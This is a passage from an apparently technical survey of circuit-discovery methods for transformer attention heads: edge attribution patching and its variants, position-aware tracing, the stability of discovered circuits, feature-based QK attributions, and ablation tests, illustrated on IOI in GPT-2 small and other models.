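Here o is the upstream component's output, and g is the gradient of the logit difference with respect to the downstream component's input. The gradient gives the change in the logit difference for a small change in that input. Two forward passes compute all the outputs and one backward pass computes all the gradients, so scoring each edge then takes only a dot product.

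Syed and colleagues found that, on average across their tasks, EAP recovered known circuits better than earlier methods, including ACDC. This comparison measures how well EAP ranks the edges of published circuits, and it can rank them well even if its estimates are inaccurate.

The estimates can be far off when attention is concentrated on one token. In the example, the gradient along the second axis is 0.54 and C's output changes by −2 along that axis, so EAP estimates an effect of −1.08. This is less than a third of the actual effect, −3.62, because the softmax is nearly flat at the clean scores.

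EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) reduces this error by averaging the gradient over several points between the altered and clean prompts. Wu and Barez (2025), in *Query Circuits*, write the estimate for m steps as

(o_altered − o_clean) · (1/m) Σ_k g(z' + (k/m)(z − z')), for k from 1 to m

where z and z' are the token embeddings of the clean and altered prompts. If C's output moves in a straight line between its altered and clean values, five steps give −3.58. In a real model, activations don't usually move in a straight line when the embeddings do, so the estimate can remain inaccurate even with many steps. Averaging only the gradients at the two ends wouldn't help here, because the softmax is equally flat at both.

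*When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes a second-order correction instead. A standard second-order term also accounts for how fast the gradient changes. In the example, it would move the estimate from −1.08 to −4.03, which is closer to the true value but too large.

The table compares the number of runs for one prompt in GPT-2 small, with edges shared across tokens.

| Method | Altered prompt | Forward passes | Backward passes |
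|---|---|---|---|
| Path patching | yes | two per edge, about 65,000 | none |
| ACDC | yes | one or two per edge, about 32,000 to 65,000 | none |
| EAP | yes | 2 | 1 |
| EAP-IG with 20 steps | yes | about 20 | about 20 |
| SVT or ACC++ | no | 1 | none |

The integrated gradients in ACC++ cover only one head's softmax, so they don't require running the model again. SVT and ACC++ still have to process the stored vectors for every head they follow.

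EAP and single-pass tracing both need little enough compute to run on many prompts, so the choice between them depends mainly on which effect one wants to measure. EAP estimates an edge's effect on the output, while SVT and ACC++ measure its effect on a head's attention, and that effect may matter little for the output. Franco and colleagues nevertheless report high overlap between ACC++ circuits and those found by patching.

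### Why a shared edge can be misleading

Treating an edge as the same at every token saves computation but loses the detail that token-by-token tracing is meant to provide. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) describes three resulting problems.

An edge shared across tokens makes the circuit larger, because including it at one token includes it at all of them. Head 8.6 feeds name mover 9.9 at the last token of an IOI prompt, but a circuit with a shared edge also includes this connection at "went" and "store".

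Summing scores across tokens can also hide important edges. An edge with an effect of 100 at one token and −100 at another has a total of zero. Many small effects can also outweigh a large one. In a 15-token prompt, an edge that contributes 0.2 at every token has a total of 3 and ranks above an edge that contributes 2 at a single token.

Haklay and colleagues measured both kinds of error on IOI in GPT-2 small. To measure cancellation, they ranked the edges once by adding absolute scores over tokens, and once by adding signed scores, so that positive and negative scores could cancel within each prompt. The top 1% of edges in the two rankings differed by 17.1%. Rankings made with the same rule on different subsets of the data differed by only 3.9%.

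To measure the overcounting of small effects, they compared the sum of absolute scores with the largest absolute score at any token. The top 1% of edges differed by 17.5% between the two scores, compared with 3.6% between different subsets of the data. Most of the top edges stayed the same in both tests, so a ranking with shared edges can still be useful, but changing the score would replace about one in six of them.

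### Scoring edges between tokens

Haklay and colleagues propose position-aware edge attribution patching (PEAP), which gives every component a separate node at each token. The EAP formula still scores connections at a single token, such as an upstream head's output entering a downstream head's key input. It can't score how attention moves information between tokens, so PEAP adds edges within each attention head.

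For a head attending from destination token i to source token j, there are three such edges:

- The value edge replaces the value at j with its altered version and keeps the attention weights.
- The key edge replaces the key at j and recomputes the softmax.
- The query edge replaces the query at i, but only in the score for token j, and recomputes the softmax.

In each case, PEAP calculates the head's new output at i exactly. It then multiplies the change in that output by the gradient of the logit difference with respect to the output. The approximation therefore begins only after the head, which avoids the error from a flat softmax at this step. PEAP still uses the ordinary EAP estimate for the connections into the head at a single token.

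PEAP represents an edge in the sense used so far as a path of two edges. For example, previous-token head 4.11 feeds the key of induction head 5.5 at "went", and 5.5 reads that key when attending from the second "John". PEAP has one edge from 4.11 to 5.5's key input at "went" and another within 5.5 from "went" to the second "John".

PEAP's query edge is easy to misread because it changes only one token's score, while a changed query normally affects all of a head's scores. In the example, suppose the altered prompt changes only A's output. The altered query lowers both scores by 6, so the attention stays the same. PEAP's query edge to the first token lowers only that token's score, from 23 to 17, while the other stays at 20. The first token's weight falls from 0.953 to 0.047, which makes the edge look decisive. The connection from A to H's query still gets the correct score of zero, so the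 two steps have to be read together.

PEAP builds a circuit starting from the output at the last token. It repeatedly takes the edges that lead into nodes already in the circuit and adds the one with the largest absolute score, until the circuit has the chosen number of edges. It then removes any node that has no path back to an embedding.

The full graph is large. On IOI prompts it has about 593,000 edges in GPT-2 small and 25.7 million in Llama-3-8B.

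### Schemas for prompts of different lengths

PEAP averages each edge's score over many prompts, which is simple if token 7 has the same role in all of them. In most datasets it doesn't. Haklay and colleagues deal with this by dividing every prompt into the same sequence of labelled spans, which they call a schema. For IOI prompts in which the indirect object comes first, their schema has nine spans:

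When | Mary | and | John | went | to the store, | John | gave a drink | to

A longer phrase in place of "to the store" would still fill a single span. PEAP adds the scores of all edges that connect the same two spans, averages the totals over prompts, and builds the circuit from these averages. To test the circuit on a prompt, it converts each edge between spans into all the corresponding edges between tokens.

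Schemas therefore keep some of the problems of shared edges. Positive and negative scores can still cancel within the span "to the store,", and an edge needed at "store" is also included at the span's other tokens. Giving important tokens their own spans limits these problems.

The spans must also appear in the same order in every prompt, so Haklay and colleagues had to treat the two name orders in IOI as separate datasets. A schema could cover both orders by putting the two names in one span, but this would mix the signals at the indirect object with those at the subject.

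Writing a schema by hand requires knowledge of the task, so Haklay and colleagues also had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write and apply schemas. It proposed three schemas, each from a different sample of five prompts, and merged them. In one version, it also received a mask showing which tokens most influenced the model under study, and was told to give those tokens their own spans.

On the year-completion task, the language model put all four digits of the starting year in one span when it worked without the mask. With the mask, it gave the last two digits a separate span, as in the human schema. This split matters because the last two digits set the lower limit for the answer.

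The automatic procedure wasn't fully reliable. On one IOI dataset, the share of prompts validly divided into spans ranged from 48% to 92% over three attempts without the mask. Haklay and colleagues used the best of three attempts for each dataset.

### Smaller circuits at the same faithfulness

Haklay and colleagues used 500 prompts to find each circuit and another 500 to test it. They measured "hard faithfulness", the share of prompts on which the circuit predicts the same token as the full model. The position-aware circuits reached high faithfulness with far fewer edges on year completion in GPT-2 small, on IOI in both GPT-2 small and Llama-3-8B, and on a test of gender bias in Llama-3-8B. On year completion, the difference was several orders of magnitude.

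Some of this saving follows from the definitions. A year-completion prompt has 12 tokens, so one shared edge stands for 12 position-specific ones, which accounts for a factor of roughly 12. A saving of several orders of magnitude must also come from choosing better edges, as we would expect if cancellation and overcounting distort the shared ranking.

Circuits from automatic schemas with the mask were about as faithful as those from human schemas. On IOI in Llama-3-8B, the automatic ones were slightly more faithful, perhaps because the human schema came from research on GPT-2 small.

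### How the altered prompt defines an effect

Patching can detect only what differs between the two prompts. In the IOI experiments, the altered sentence has the same grammar and the same verb as the clean one. Head 2.8, which attends to the verb of giving, will therefore write much the same output in both, and patching it will change little. SVT doesn't compare prompts, so it does draw edges from 2.8. This may be one reason its trace contains heads that the 2022 search missed. To detect general grammatical processing, a patching search would need altered prompts with different grammar.

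Some tasks have no obvious choice of altered prompt. The gender-bias test uses sentences like "The doctor offered apples to the nurse because she had too many of them", followed by a question about who "she" is. Changing the pronoun would isolate a different part of the mechanism than changing the stereotype would. Haklay and colleagues avoided choosing between the two by replacing activations with averages over 16 sentences of all types.

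Averages and zeros can give the model activations it would never produce. But prompt-based replacements aren't always better. Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on two tiny transformers compiled from known programs, so the correct circuits were certain. ACDC did poorly with activations from altered prompts but recovered the circuits perfectly with zeros.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) altered inputs to GPT-2 small by adding random noise to the token embeddings, and found that the selected edges changed with the strength of the noise. The overlap between circuits varied most at an amplitude of about 0.2. They recommend repeating a search at several strengths to see which edges persist.

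### How stable the selected edges are

Méloux and colleagues also examined how much an edge's score varies from prompt to prompt. When they calculated exact patching effects for GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of an edge's score was often about half its mean. With EAP estimates, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean, so the approximation adds considerable noise. Some variation in the exact scores is expected because GPT-2 small uses different circuits for the two name orders.

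To see how this affects whole circuits, they resampled each dataset 100 times with replacement and ran EAP-IG on each resample. They compared circuits by the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The average across three models and three tasks was 0.56, at which two circuits of 100 edges each would share about 72.

Circuits were more similar when Méloux and colleagues generated new datasets (0.79) or paraphrased the prompts (0.80). The figure for resampling may be lower partly because a sample drawn with replacement contains only about 63% of the original prompts, some of them several times.

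The choice of settings had an even larger effect in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. On IOI, the overlap between one variant's circuit and the most typical circuit was only 0.07. However, these circuits were small, with nine and six edges, and shared one. They also gave a different answer from the full model on at least about 70% of prompts, so their disagreement is weak evidence about circuits that do reproduce the model's behaviour. On subject–verb agreement, where the circuits had 16 to 25 edges, the overlaps were at least 0.53, although those circuits were no more faithful.

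Méloux and colleagues suggest an average Jaccard index of 0.8 over at least 100 resampled datasets as a tentative minimum for calling a circuit stable. One could also test SVT this way, by resampling the 256 IOI prompts and checking which edges still pass the cutoff. A single-pass trace at least avoids variation from the altered prompt.

### Patching on a single prompt

Averaging over prompts hides differences between them, but Wu and Barez found that EAP-IG does worse without averaging. With a limit of 1,000 edges in GPT-2 small, a circuit based on average scores recovered about 65% of the model's performance on the IOI dataset, while circuits for individual prompts recovered less than 50% on average. They chose EAP-IG because it was the most effective method in Mueller and colleagues' benchmark.

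Wu and Barez give two likely reasons for the drop. Gradients are noisy, and averaging removes some of that noise. EAP-IG also scores each edge separately, even though the effect of patching two edges together isn't the sum of their individual effects.

Single prompts also require a different measure of success. The usual one divides the circuit's improvement over the altered prompt by the full model's improvement, which can give absurd values when the full model improves only slightly. In one multiple-choice question, the model scored −0.04 on the clean prompt and −0.16 on the altered one, while the circuit scored 0.10. The usual measure gives 2.15, or 215% of the model's performance. Wu and Barez use normalised deviation faithfulness (NDF) instead:

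NDF = 1 − min(|model − circuit| / |model − altered|, 1)

NDF is 1 if the circuit's score matches the model's, and 0 if the two differ by at least the gap between the model's scores on the clean and altered prompts. Here the scores differ by 0.14 and the gap is 0.12, so the circuit's NDF is 0.

One way to find better circuits for a single prompt is to score the edges on that prompt and on nine paraphrases, build a circuit from each set of scores, and keep the one with the highest NDF on the original prompt. In tests with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, circuits of 5,000 edges (1.3% of the total) reached an average NDF of 0.6. EAP-IG on the original prompt alone needed about 200,000 edges to reach the same NDF. Averaging the scores over the paraphrases was no better than using one prompt.

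This shows that small circuits can reproduce much of the model's score on a question, but the results look better than a typical trace because the procedure picks the best of ten circuits using the same prompt and measure used for the reported results. A circuit can also match the model's score while using different connections from the ones the model relies on.

Two further tests address this concern. For one IOI prompt, Wu and Barez compared the circuits from the prompt and its substitutes with the circuit averaged over the dataset, each with 500 edges. All the circuits shared 66 edges, whereas two random circuits of that size would share about eight. This is evidence of a common core, but most of each circuit's edges were missing from at least one of the others.

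They also tested 32 prompts on which GPT-2 small had a strong gender bias. Removing gender-related features found in the circuit with the highest NDF reduced the bias by 0.81 logits on average, compared with 0.23 for the circuit with the lowest. The highest-NDF circuits were therefore more useful for finding features that affect the bias, although the test removed features within the circuits and not individual edges.

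## Working out what information an edge carries

An edge from S-inhibition head 8.6 to the query of name mover 9.9 shows that 8.6 affects 9.9, but not what information it sends. Researchers can describe that information in words or express it using features that a separate network has learned. Both approaches have revealed that some heads do several unrelated jobs and that several heads can share a job, so individual heads may not be the right nodes for the graph.

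### Pairing a query-side direction with its key-side partner

The downstream head's attention score depends on both the destination token and the token it attends to, so a useful description of what an edge carries has to cover both. Suppose an upstream head wrote along a direction p at the destination token, and p marks names. The downstream head might then attend to another name, a verb or a comma, and a list of tokens with a large component along p wouldn't show which.

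Franco and colleagues therefore pair each query-side direction with the key-side direction that gives the highest score with it. For unit vectors p and q, the score is p^T Ω q, and the best partner for p is

q = Ω^T p / ‖Ω^T p‖

If p is u_k, its partner is v_k. If p mixes several slices, its partner gives more weight to the stronger ones. For example, if Ω = diag(4, 1, 1) and p = (0.6, 0.8, 0), then Ω^T p is (2.4, 0.8, 0) and the partner q is (0.95, 0.32, 0). For a key-side signal q, the partner is Ωq scaled to unit length.

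### Retrieving text that activates the pair

To find out what a pair responds to, Franco and colleagues run the model on 10,000 texts from The Pile, cut into pieces of 32 tokens. They score every pair of tokens as

(x_i · p) × (q · x_j)

and keep the 40 highest-scoring contexts. A language model, a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, reads these contexts with the destination and source tokens marked. It writes one short description, or none if it isn't more than 90% certain.

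For the signal from head 8.6 to head 9.9 in the "Jack and Kelly" sentence, Franco and colleagues print ten contexts. Most are computer code and mathematical notation, with pairs such as "ballX = x" and "ballY = y", and one comes from a medical text about the proteins IRS-1 and IRS-2. The signal's description is "the second element in a parallel pair or sequence". It fits the contexts well, but none of them contains two people's names, so applying it to "Kelly" is an extrapolation. Franco and colleagues used a stronger model, Gemini 3 Flash, to write the descriptions for the circuits they examined by hand, including this one, so the success rates they report for automatic descriptions don't apply directly to this example.

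The product of two negative components is positive, so the scoring formula can rank a context high because both tokens point away from p and q. If p marked second items and −p marked first items, the 40 contexts could include both. A tracer can avoid this by listing contexts with positive and negative values of x_i · p separately.

The descriptions also contain less information about the upstream head than they appear to. Most ACC++ signals use a single slice, and for these p is either u_k or −u_k, whatever the upstream head wrote. The product in the formula is the same for both, so every upstream head that writes along that slice gets the same contexts on every prompt. The description covers what the downstream head responds to along the slice. A tracer could learn when a particular upstream head sends such a signal by ranking contexts by that head's own output along u_k.

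### How many descriptions pass the test

A second language model, Gemma-3-27B-IT, is used to test each description. It receives 20 of the highest-scoring contexts mixed with 20 random ones and labels each by whether the marked tokens fit the description. Franco and colleagues count a signal as interpretable if the model labels significantly more top contexts than random ones as fitting, after a correction that limits the expected share of false positives to 5%.

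They applied this test to the signals from 100 IOI prompts. The table gives median accuracy (the share of the 40 contexts that the judge classified correctly), precision (the share of accepted contexts that were top contexts) and recall (the share of top contexts that the judge accepted).

| Model | Signals | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Interpretable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 13,406 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.85 | 63% |
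| Pythia-160M | 15,316 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.85 | 50% |
| Gemma-2 2B | 22,223 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.80 | 31% |

Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.50, and the baseline, a median for features from sparse autoencoders, is 0.76. GPT-2 small comes fairly close to the baseline, but Gemma's median is only 0.60. Franco and colleagues took the baseline from earlier work, so differences between the models and test conditions may account for some of the gap.

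The medians also show how loose an acceptable description can be. At GPT-2's median precision and recall, a description fits 17 of the 20 top contexts and about 8 of the 20 random ones. Fisher's exact test, which Franco and colleagues use, gives this result a p-value of about 0.004 before the correction, and the description would count as a success. At Gemma's medians, a description fits 16 top contexts and about 12 random ones, for a p-value of about 0.15.

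The test is also easier than it could be, because the 20 top contexts are among the 40 that the first model used to write the description. Testing on fresh contexts would show whether the description generalises. The first model's confidence can't replace the test, because it described more than 99% of signals in each of the three models, while the test rejected between 37% and 69%.

A description that passes the test has some connection to the text that activates the pair, but it may be incomplete, and the property it describes may not be what made the head attend on the traced prompt. Franco and colleagues call the interpretations suggestive rather than conclusive.

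### Several functions in one head

Because these descriptions belong to slices, one head can have several. Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, looked for such separate functions in GPT-2 small. They gave every singular direction in the attention and MLP matrices an adjustable weight between 0 and 1, then trained these weights to preserve the model's predictions while keeping as few directions as possible. On IOI, about 9% of the directions gave an accuracy of 0.70, compared with 0.79 for the full model. On year completion, the method kept about 5%, but the exact-match score was only 0.33.

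In name mover 9.6, Ahmad and colleagues interpreted three of the directions that received high weights:

- Direction 7 separates names from actions. Names had an average value of +3.52 and action words an average of −4.44.
- Direction 28 also responds to names, often more strongly at the first mention. In one sentence, "Kevin" scored 5.22 the first time and 2.07 the second.
- Direction 1 marks the first token of the text, with a value 20 to 25 times larger than at later tokens.

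Finding separate directions doesn't explain how the head chooses the right name. In "Jerry and Mary went to the school. Mary gave a raspberry to", direction 7 has a value of +2.87 for "Jerry", the right answer, and +2.78 for "Mary", so it could help the head find names but hardly distinguishes between these two. Direction 1 may have more to do with the attention that inactive heads give to the first token. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't establish what each direction causes.

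*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a tool for examining heads on varied text, gives a clearer example of unrelated functions in a much larger model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. One early head was already known to help measure line width by attending from one line break to the previous one. On ordinary text, the head also attends from "776" to "1" when the tokenizer splits the year 1776, and from "ability" to "interpret" when it splits "interpretability". The head's queries, keys and outputs form separate clusters for the three behaviours, as we would expect if the behaviours use different directions.

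Much of what this head does is unrelated to line width, though someone tracing it only on line breaks would reasonably call it a line-width head. An edge into the head therefore needs to record the slice or signal as well as the head's name.

### A score as a sum over pairs of features

Singular vectors have to be perpendicular, so a slice can mix several features when those features overlap. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, avoid this by using learned features in place of slices. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the residual stream at each token as

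x_i = Σ_f a_f f + bias + error

where f is a feature's direction, a_f is its strength at that token, and the error is whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. Substituting this for both tokens splits the attention score into QK attributions:

score(i, j) = Σ_f Σ_g a_f b_g (f^T Ω g) + terms involving a bias or an error

Here f indexes the features at the destination, and g indexes the features at the source, which have strengths b_g. Each term in the double sum is the amount that one destination feature and one source feature together add to the score.

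In the earlier example, a head responds to two pairs of overlapping features, x_1 with y_1 and x_2 with y_2. When only x_1 and y_1 were present, two slices contributed 0.8 and 0.2 to the score of 1. Splitting the score by feature pairs gives a single term of 1. If the source contains y_2 instead of y_1, the pair x_1 and y_2 contributes 0.6, because x_1 overlaps with x_2. A list of feature pairs would show this unintended match as a separate entry.

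The drawback of using feature pairs is a longer list of terms. A head in GPT-2 small has at most 64 slices, but two tokens with 100 active features each have 10,000 feature pairs. Kamath and colleagues sort the terms by size and read the largest.

When a prompt mentions "Aunt Mary Sue" and later ends with "Aunt Mary", Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sue". Two kinds of match raise the scores of the heads responsible. Features for "Mary" at the destination match features for "the token after Mary" at the source, and features for the name of an aunt or uncle match each other. Pairs that mix the two kinds contribute little, so the interaction has a rank of at least two, and no single slice could represent it completely.

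### Attaching heads to the edges of an attribution graph

QK attributions explain why a head attended to a token, but not whether that attention affected anything later. Kamath and colleagues connect them to attribution graphs, in which nodes are features at particular tokens and edges show how much one feature contributes to a later one. Earlier versions of these graphs treated attention weights as fixed and added up the contributions of all heads. They could show that the model answered "Sally" because of information at an earlier "Sally", but not why any head attended there.

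The new version divides each edge between tokens among the heads that carry it. For a feature s at the source token and a feature t at the destination in the next layer, the share of head h, called its head loading, is

a_s × a_t × A_ij × (s^T OV_h t)

This is a value calculation like those in the section on the value path, but with features in place of upstream heads' outputs. The tracer then looks up the QK attributions of the heads with the largest loadings. Together, the two steps cover queries, keys and values, whereas SVT and ACC++ follow only queries and keys.

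The formula works only if information passes through one head at a time. The number of possible chains of heads between two features grows exponentially with the number of layers between them. Kamath and colleagues therefore train an autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer and draw edges only between neighbouring layers. But influence through the MLPs is then no longer linear, so an attribution may hold only for the prompt being analysed.

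### A worked example

Asked to answer yes or no to "The color of a banana is yellow?", Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Yes". If the sentence says "red", it answers "No". Kamath and colleagues expected the model to recall the right colour and compare it with the colour in the question. They didn't find clear evidence of this, and their trace pointed to another mechanism:

1. Tracing back from "Yes" in the first graph leads to a feature for plausible properties of things. Tracing back from "No" in the second leads to a feature for discordant statements. Both features receive strong input from the token "banana".
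2. The features at "banana" that supply this input are mostly generic ones for nouns. They differ somewhat between the two prompts, but not in a way that explains the different answers.
3. The head loadings do differ clearly. One set of heads, which Kamath and colleagues call concordance heads, carries the edge in the yellow prompt. Another set, the discordance heads, carries it in the red prompt.
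4. The QK attributions explain the switch. Features for yellow at the destination and for banana at the source raise the scores of the concordance heads and lower those of the discordance heads. Red and banana have the opposite effect.

To test this account, the researchers changed only the input to these heads' queries on the yellow prompt, weakening a yellow feature and adding a red one. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended to it more, and the answer changed to "No". The same heads behaved similarly on "18+5=23?", so they may check for consistency in general.

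A graph of features alone would not have shown the central step in this example, because the edge from "banana" looked much the same in both prompts and the difference was in which heads carried it.

### Limits of feature-based explanations

The main limit, which Kamath and colleagues acknowledge, is that QK attributions explain a score, while attention depends on competition between scores. Attributions for competing tokens are available, including negative ones, but a researcher has to look through them by hand. Combining feature pairs with the ranking ACC++ uses for its candidates could automate this.

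The error terms also carry some of the information. In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, Kamath and colleagues found that heads attend to the right option through a feature for correct answers. They could not trace in detail how that feature arose, because the error terms obscured the inputs from other tokens. In models with rotary positions, part of the attention score depends on the distance between the two tokens, which isn't a feature of either one.

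A feature's label can also suggest a simpler rule than the one the head follows. In the head that joins the two parts of a year, the attributions pair a feature for "1" with a feature for the three digits that follow, which suggests that the head responds to every year from 1000 to 1999. But when Luger and colleagues tried different years in the same sentence, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986.

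Even so, features can reveal connections that aren't apparent from the tokens. In a text about a trip to Zambia, Luger and colleagues saw a head attend from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated "a". The largest term in its QK attributions paired an Ivory Coast feature on "Ivory" with a Zambia feature on "a". They then looked for an earlier head that attended from this "a" to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian charity, and found one whose OV matrix writes the Zambian features that the later head's key reads.

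This edge goes through the key input at "a", and its content would have been hard to guess from the text. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced the later head's attention to "a" from 0.87 to 0.08, which supports the idea that the head responds to a mismatch between countries. However, the replacement tests only the query side. Removing the Zambian features that the earlier head wrote at "a" would test the edge itself.

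### Replacing heads with smaller units

The methods so far look for structure inside the model's own heads. In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) instead train a replacement for each attention layer, made of thousands of small heads that each write along a single direction. The replacement receives the same input as the original layer and learns to reproduce its output, using only the most active small heads at each token.

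| Model | Original heads per layer | Small heads per layer | Small heads active per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 12 | about 6,000 | 64 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | about 32,000 | 128 |

Only the output of each small head is one-dimensional. He and colleagues gave the queries and keys as many dimensions as in the original heads, because performance dropped with fewer. To save parameters, they had each group of 64 small heads in Pythia share one set of query and key weights, which leaves 96 separate QK matrices per layer. The drop in performance suggests that where a head attends often depends on more than a match between one query direction and one key direction, even when the head outputs a single feature.

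Some of the small heads have narrow functions. One in Pythia performs induction only for the word "you". In Llama, for the prompt "36+62=", three small heads carry information about the first number to the last token. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and a third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8, so 36 is the only number that fits all three.

The small heads in Pythia were about as interpretable as sparse autoencoder features under automatic scoring. In 24 comparisons across layers, the small heads scored higher in six and lower in three, with no significant difference in the other 15.

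He and colleagues report that about a quarter of the small heads correspond to functions spread across several original heads. The one for "you", for example, draws almost equally on heads 5.0 and 5.7. The original model may combine several functions in too few heads, just as it represents more features than it has dimensions. But the replacement is a different network with eight times as many parameters per attention layer, and its training rewards sparse explanations, so it could represent the layer's output accurately with units that the original model doesn't use.

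### One behaviour across several heads

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) decompose a model's own weights instead of building a replacement with a different structure. They trained a language model with 67 million parameters and four layers of six heads each, then split its attention and MLP matrices into subcomponents. Each subcomponent is a rank-one matrix, so it reads one direction and writes one direction.

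Training encourages the pieces to add up to the original weights and to be needed at as few tokens as possible. Removing the unneeded pieces, fully or partly and in any combination, must also leave the output nearly unchanged. To enforce this, the method searches for the removals that change the output most and trains against them. About 10,000 pieces remained in use, and an average of 205 were needed at each token.

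The pieces can span heads because the method decomposes the query weights of all six heads in a layer as one matrix. A query piece c reads a single direction r_c from the residual stream and writes a separate part, w_c^h, into the query of each head h. Key pieces work the same way, so the score in head h is

score(i, j) = Σ_c Σ_m (x_i · r_c) × (w_c^h)^T R w_m^h × (r_m · x_j)

where c runs over query pieces, m runs over key pieces, and R is the rotation for the distance between the tokens. Singular vectors, by contrast, belong to one head at a time.

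Bushnaq and colleagues used this to study attention to the previous token. A standard test averages the attention each head gives to that token. It picks out head 1.1, which averages about 60%, but several other heads in the same layer also give the previous token a substantial share.

The largest query piece in the layer, number 316, and the largest key piece, number 329, are needed at nearly every token. Together they raise the scores of nearby tokens and either barely change or lower those of distant tokens. They do this in several heads, though their weights are largest in head 1.1.

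When the researchers then removed query piece 316 from the model, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had attended to them strongly. Removing any other query piece did not distinguishably change the average pattern. Subtracting only the interaction between pieces 316 and 329 from the scores also eliminated most of the attention to recent tokens. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that the layer computes previous-token behaviour across its heads.

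The ablation shows that several heads depend on the same query piece. These heads may carry out parts of one computation, or they may run similar computations in parallel from the same input. If two heads formed separate previous-token queries from one residual-stream direction, the method could represent both queries with a single piece, and its training would favour doing so. Removing that piece would then disable both heads, even if neither depended on the other.

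Bushnaq and colleagues compared the subspaces that the heads' OV matrices read from and found about as much overlap as between random subspaces, or slightly less. The heads therefore seem to attend to the same nearby tokens but copy mostly different information from them, which gives some support to the parallel reading. These comparisons are weak evidence, as the researchers themselves say.

### What this means for graphs of heads

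A graph of heads can make a behaviour look more local than it is when several heads share that behaviour. SVT's 50% firing rule would often trace head 1.1 to the previous token but omit heads that give that token 20% or 30% of their attention. Counting edges over many prompts has a similar effect when different heads do the same work on different prompts. In GPT-2 small, Franco and colleagues found that head 3.2 receives nearly the same signals when the names are in one order as head 4.7 does when they are in the other. A cutoff could remove both heads from a combined graph even though the model receives this information on every prompt.

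Sharing also makes a single edge a poor guide to importance. To stop Claude 3.5 Haiku from completing "Aunt Sally", Kamath and colleagues had to change the inputs of roughly 3–10% of its heads. They suspect later heads compensate when earlier ones stop attending, because they had to change fewer than half as many heads when they held the attention of all the others fixed.

One argument for tracing heads is that they have a basis in the architecture that learned units lack. Each head has its own softmax, so "this head stopped attending to this token" describes a definite event. The heads' outputs also add up exactly to what the attention layer writes, while the parameter decomposition is only approximate. With only the needed pieces switched on, the model's prediction error rose from 2.71 to between 2.94 and 3.02, about the level the original model had reached after a tenth of its training.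 A longer search for pieces whose removal does harm also broke the decomposition. The KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 steps and 25 after 160.

How widely a behaviour is spread across heads also varies. In the same small model, a query piece that responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems" has most of its weight in head 1.3, some in 1.5 and almost none in the other four. It interacts with a key piece for "it", mostly in 1.3, so a head-level edge would describe this behaviour quite well. Most of He and colleagues' small heads weren't spread across several original heads either. We can't infer from either result how often the edges in the IOI circuit of GPT-2 small hide a shared computation, because neither study decomposed that model.

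Head-level tracing can avoid much of the criticism if each edge records more than which two heads it connects. In Franco and colleagues' trace of the "Jack and Kelly" sentence, four heads write the same signal at "Kelly". A reader who saw four separate edges could take them for four pieces of information. Grouping the edges by slice and token shows one signal with four sources, and a tracer can still examine what each source attended to.

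## Testing whether a traced edge matters

An edge from S-inhibition head 8.6 to name mover 9.9 can stand for three claims that need separate tests: that 8.6's signal raises 9.9's attention to "Mary", that it helps the model answer "Mary", and that it does so on other prompts too. The first can be true without the others, because later components may cancel what 9.9 copies, and the model may use another route when the sentence is worded differently.

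| Claim | What to change | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| The edge changes the downstream head's attention | The signal at that head's query or key | Attention weight on the traced source token |
| The edge changes the model's answer | The signal at the upstream output or the downstream input | Logit difference between the right and wrong answers |
| The edge holds on other prompts | The signal on prompts that played no part in finding it | Both of the above, separately for each type of prompt |

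### Subtracting and adding a signal

Franco and Crovella tested the edges of their SVT graph by changing the signal that each edge carries. On an edge through the destination token, the signal is Δ = P_U o_i, the projection of the upstream head's output onto the query-side subspace. On an edge through the source token, it is Δ = P_V o_j. Ablation subtracts Δ and boosting adds it a second time. Either can happen in two places:

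- A global intervention changes the upstream head's output, so every later component can receive the altered vector.
- A local intervention changes only the vector that enters the downstream head.

A local intervention suits the first claim because it leaves the input to every other head unchanged. A global intervention shows what happens if the upstream head never writes the signal, but its effect may come through several edges. For example, head 8.6 feeds name movers 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0. If all three read similar directions, subtracting 9.9's signal from 8.6's output weakens all three connections.

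Local ablation can also have a larger effect than global ablation. Suppose an upstream head writes 2 along u_1, and an MLP between the two heads writes −1.5 along the same direction in response. The downstream head receives 0.5. Global ablation removes both contributions, so the downstream head's input falls by 0.5, to 0. Local ablation subtracts the full 2 and leaves −1.5, which is less than the downstream head would have received if the upstream head had written nothing. Franco and Crovella found some edges with larger local effects and others with larger global effects. They attribute the former to components that modify the signal between the heads, and the latter to signals that several paths share.

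Local ablation at a source token may change what the downstream head copies as well as where it attends. Franco and Crovella define local ablation as a change to the vector that enters the downstream head, and the head computes both its key and its value from that vector. If the change reaches the value too, the logit difference may fall even if the head's attention stays the same. Subtracting the signal from the key input only would test the attention alone.

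### Measuring the weight instead of the score

In the running example, downstream head H gives its two source tokens scores of 23 and 20. At the destination token, head A writes (1.5, 0, 0), which SVT selects, and head C writes (0, 1, 0), which ACC selects. The table shows the effect of changing each signal at H's query.

| Change at H's query | Score of the first token | Score of the second token | Weight on the first token |
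|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23 | 20 | 0.953 |
| Subtract A's signal | 5 | 2 | 0.953 |
| Add A's signal | 41 | 38 | 0.953 |
| Subtract C's signal | 21 | 21 | 0.500 |
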